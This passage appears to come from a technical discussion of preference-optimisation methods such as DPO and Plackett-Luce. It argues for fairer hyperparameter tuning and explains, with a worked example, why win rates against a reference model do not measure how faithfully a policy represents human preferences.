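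Tang and Feng plot how their best method's results vary with $\beta$. A fair comparison would tune $\beta$ just as thoroughly for DPO and Plackett-Luce, and would also search over the learning rate and the number of updates. Plotting win rate against distance from the reference model would then show whether a loss gives better answers at the same distance or only moves the policy further. Repeated runs would also help. Haldar and colleagues trained with five random seeds per setting, so even their small differences in rank correlation are informative on some models.

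### Win rates and faithful preferences

A higher win rate doesn't show that a policy represents preferences more faithfully. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, 60% of people prefer A, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that fits these preferences exactly under the Bradley-Terry model gives A 60% of the time. If a judge who always sides with the majority compares this policy's responses with the reference model's, counting identical responses as half a win, the policy wins 55% of the time. A policy that always gives A wins 75% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer B.

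Win rates don't closely track how well a model recovers the order of responses. In Haldar and colleagues' results for the 1.5B model, reverse KL recovered the order better than total variation but had a win rate 11 points lower. Mallows-RMJ had a slightly lower rank correlation than Plackett-Luce but a slightly higher win rate. One reason is that a win rate depends on the answers the policy writes, while a rank correlation also covers poor responses that the policy would almost never write.

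For a developer who wants good answers, the win rate is the more relevant measure, provided that the judge is sound and length is controlled. Testing faithfulness would require checking how well the policy's implicit rewards are calibrated against people's votes. Rankings from a single reward model can't substitute for those votes.
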